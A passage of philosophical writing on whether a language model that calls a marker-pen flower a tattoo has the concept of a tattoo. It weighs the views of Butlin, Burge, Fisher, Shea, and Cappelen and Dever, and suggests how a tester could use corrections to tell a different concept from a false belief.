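Suppose a model repeatedly says that a flower drawn on an arm in marker pen is a tattoo. On Butlin's view, whether the model could have the concept of a tattoo depends on its function. If it has only learned to continue text, it lacks the concept, and would lack it even if it had answered correctly. If its function concerns people's skin, the social account allows it to have the concept but grasp it only partially, and so be wrong about tattoos as Burge's patient was wrong about arthritis.

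The tester can check whether the model defers by telling it that a tattoo is ink *under* the skin, as the doctor corrected the patient about arthritis. Any change in the model's verdicts may last only for that conversation, because talking to a model usually doesn't retrain it. This matters to anyone who relies on the model in later conversations, but it doesn't show that the model failed to defer, since a patient who forgets the doctor's correction may still be ready to accept it again.

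By Fisher's standard, however, a model that cannot connect "tattoo" with how a tattoo looks or feels lacks the concept, whether or not it passes this test. On Shea's approach, the tester should say which attribute the failure concerns. Misclassifying marker-pen drawings is evidence that the model has trouble with sorting, but little evidence of whether it can combine the concept with others or simulate getting a tattoo.

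Another possibility, following Cappelen and Dever's suggestion, is that the model has a different concept, such as that of a deliberate picture on skin. (People have this concept, but a stranger one would raise the same problem.) In that case, its mistakes should follow a pattern. It should count henna designs as tattoos and leave out the small permanent dots that some hospitals use to aim radiotherapy. But a model with a false belief about tattoos could make the same mistakes, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether the model has a different concept or a false belief.

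How the model responds to correction provides more evidence. If it had a false belief, one explanation should correct both its verdicts on marker pen, henna and radiotherapy dots and its inferences about pain and removal. If it had been using another concept, it may start to apply the word correctly but still infer that removing a marker-pen flower will require a laser. If each correction fixes only the case the tester mentioned, the model probably has no settled concept for the word.
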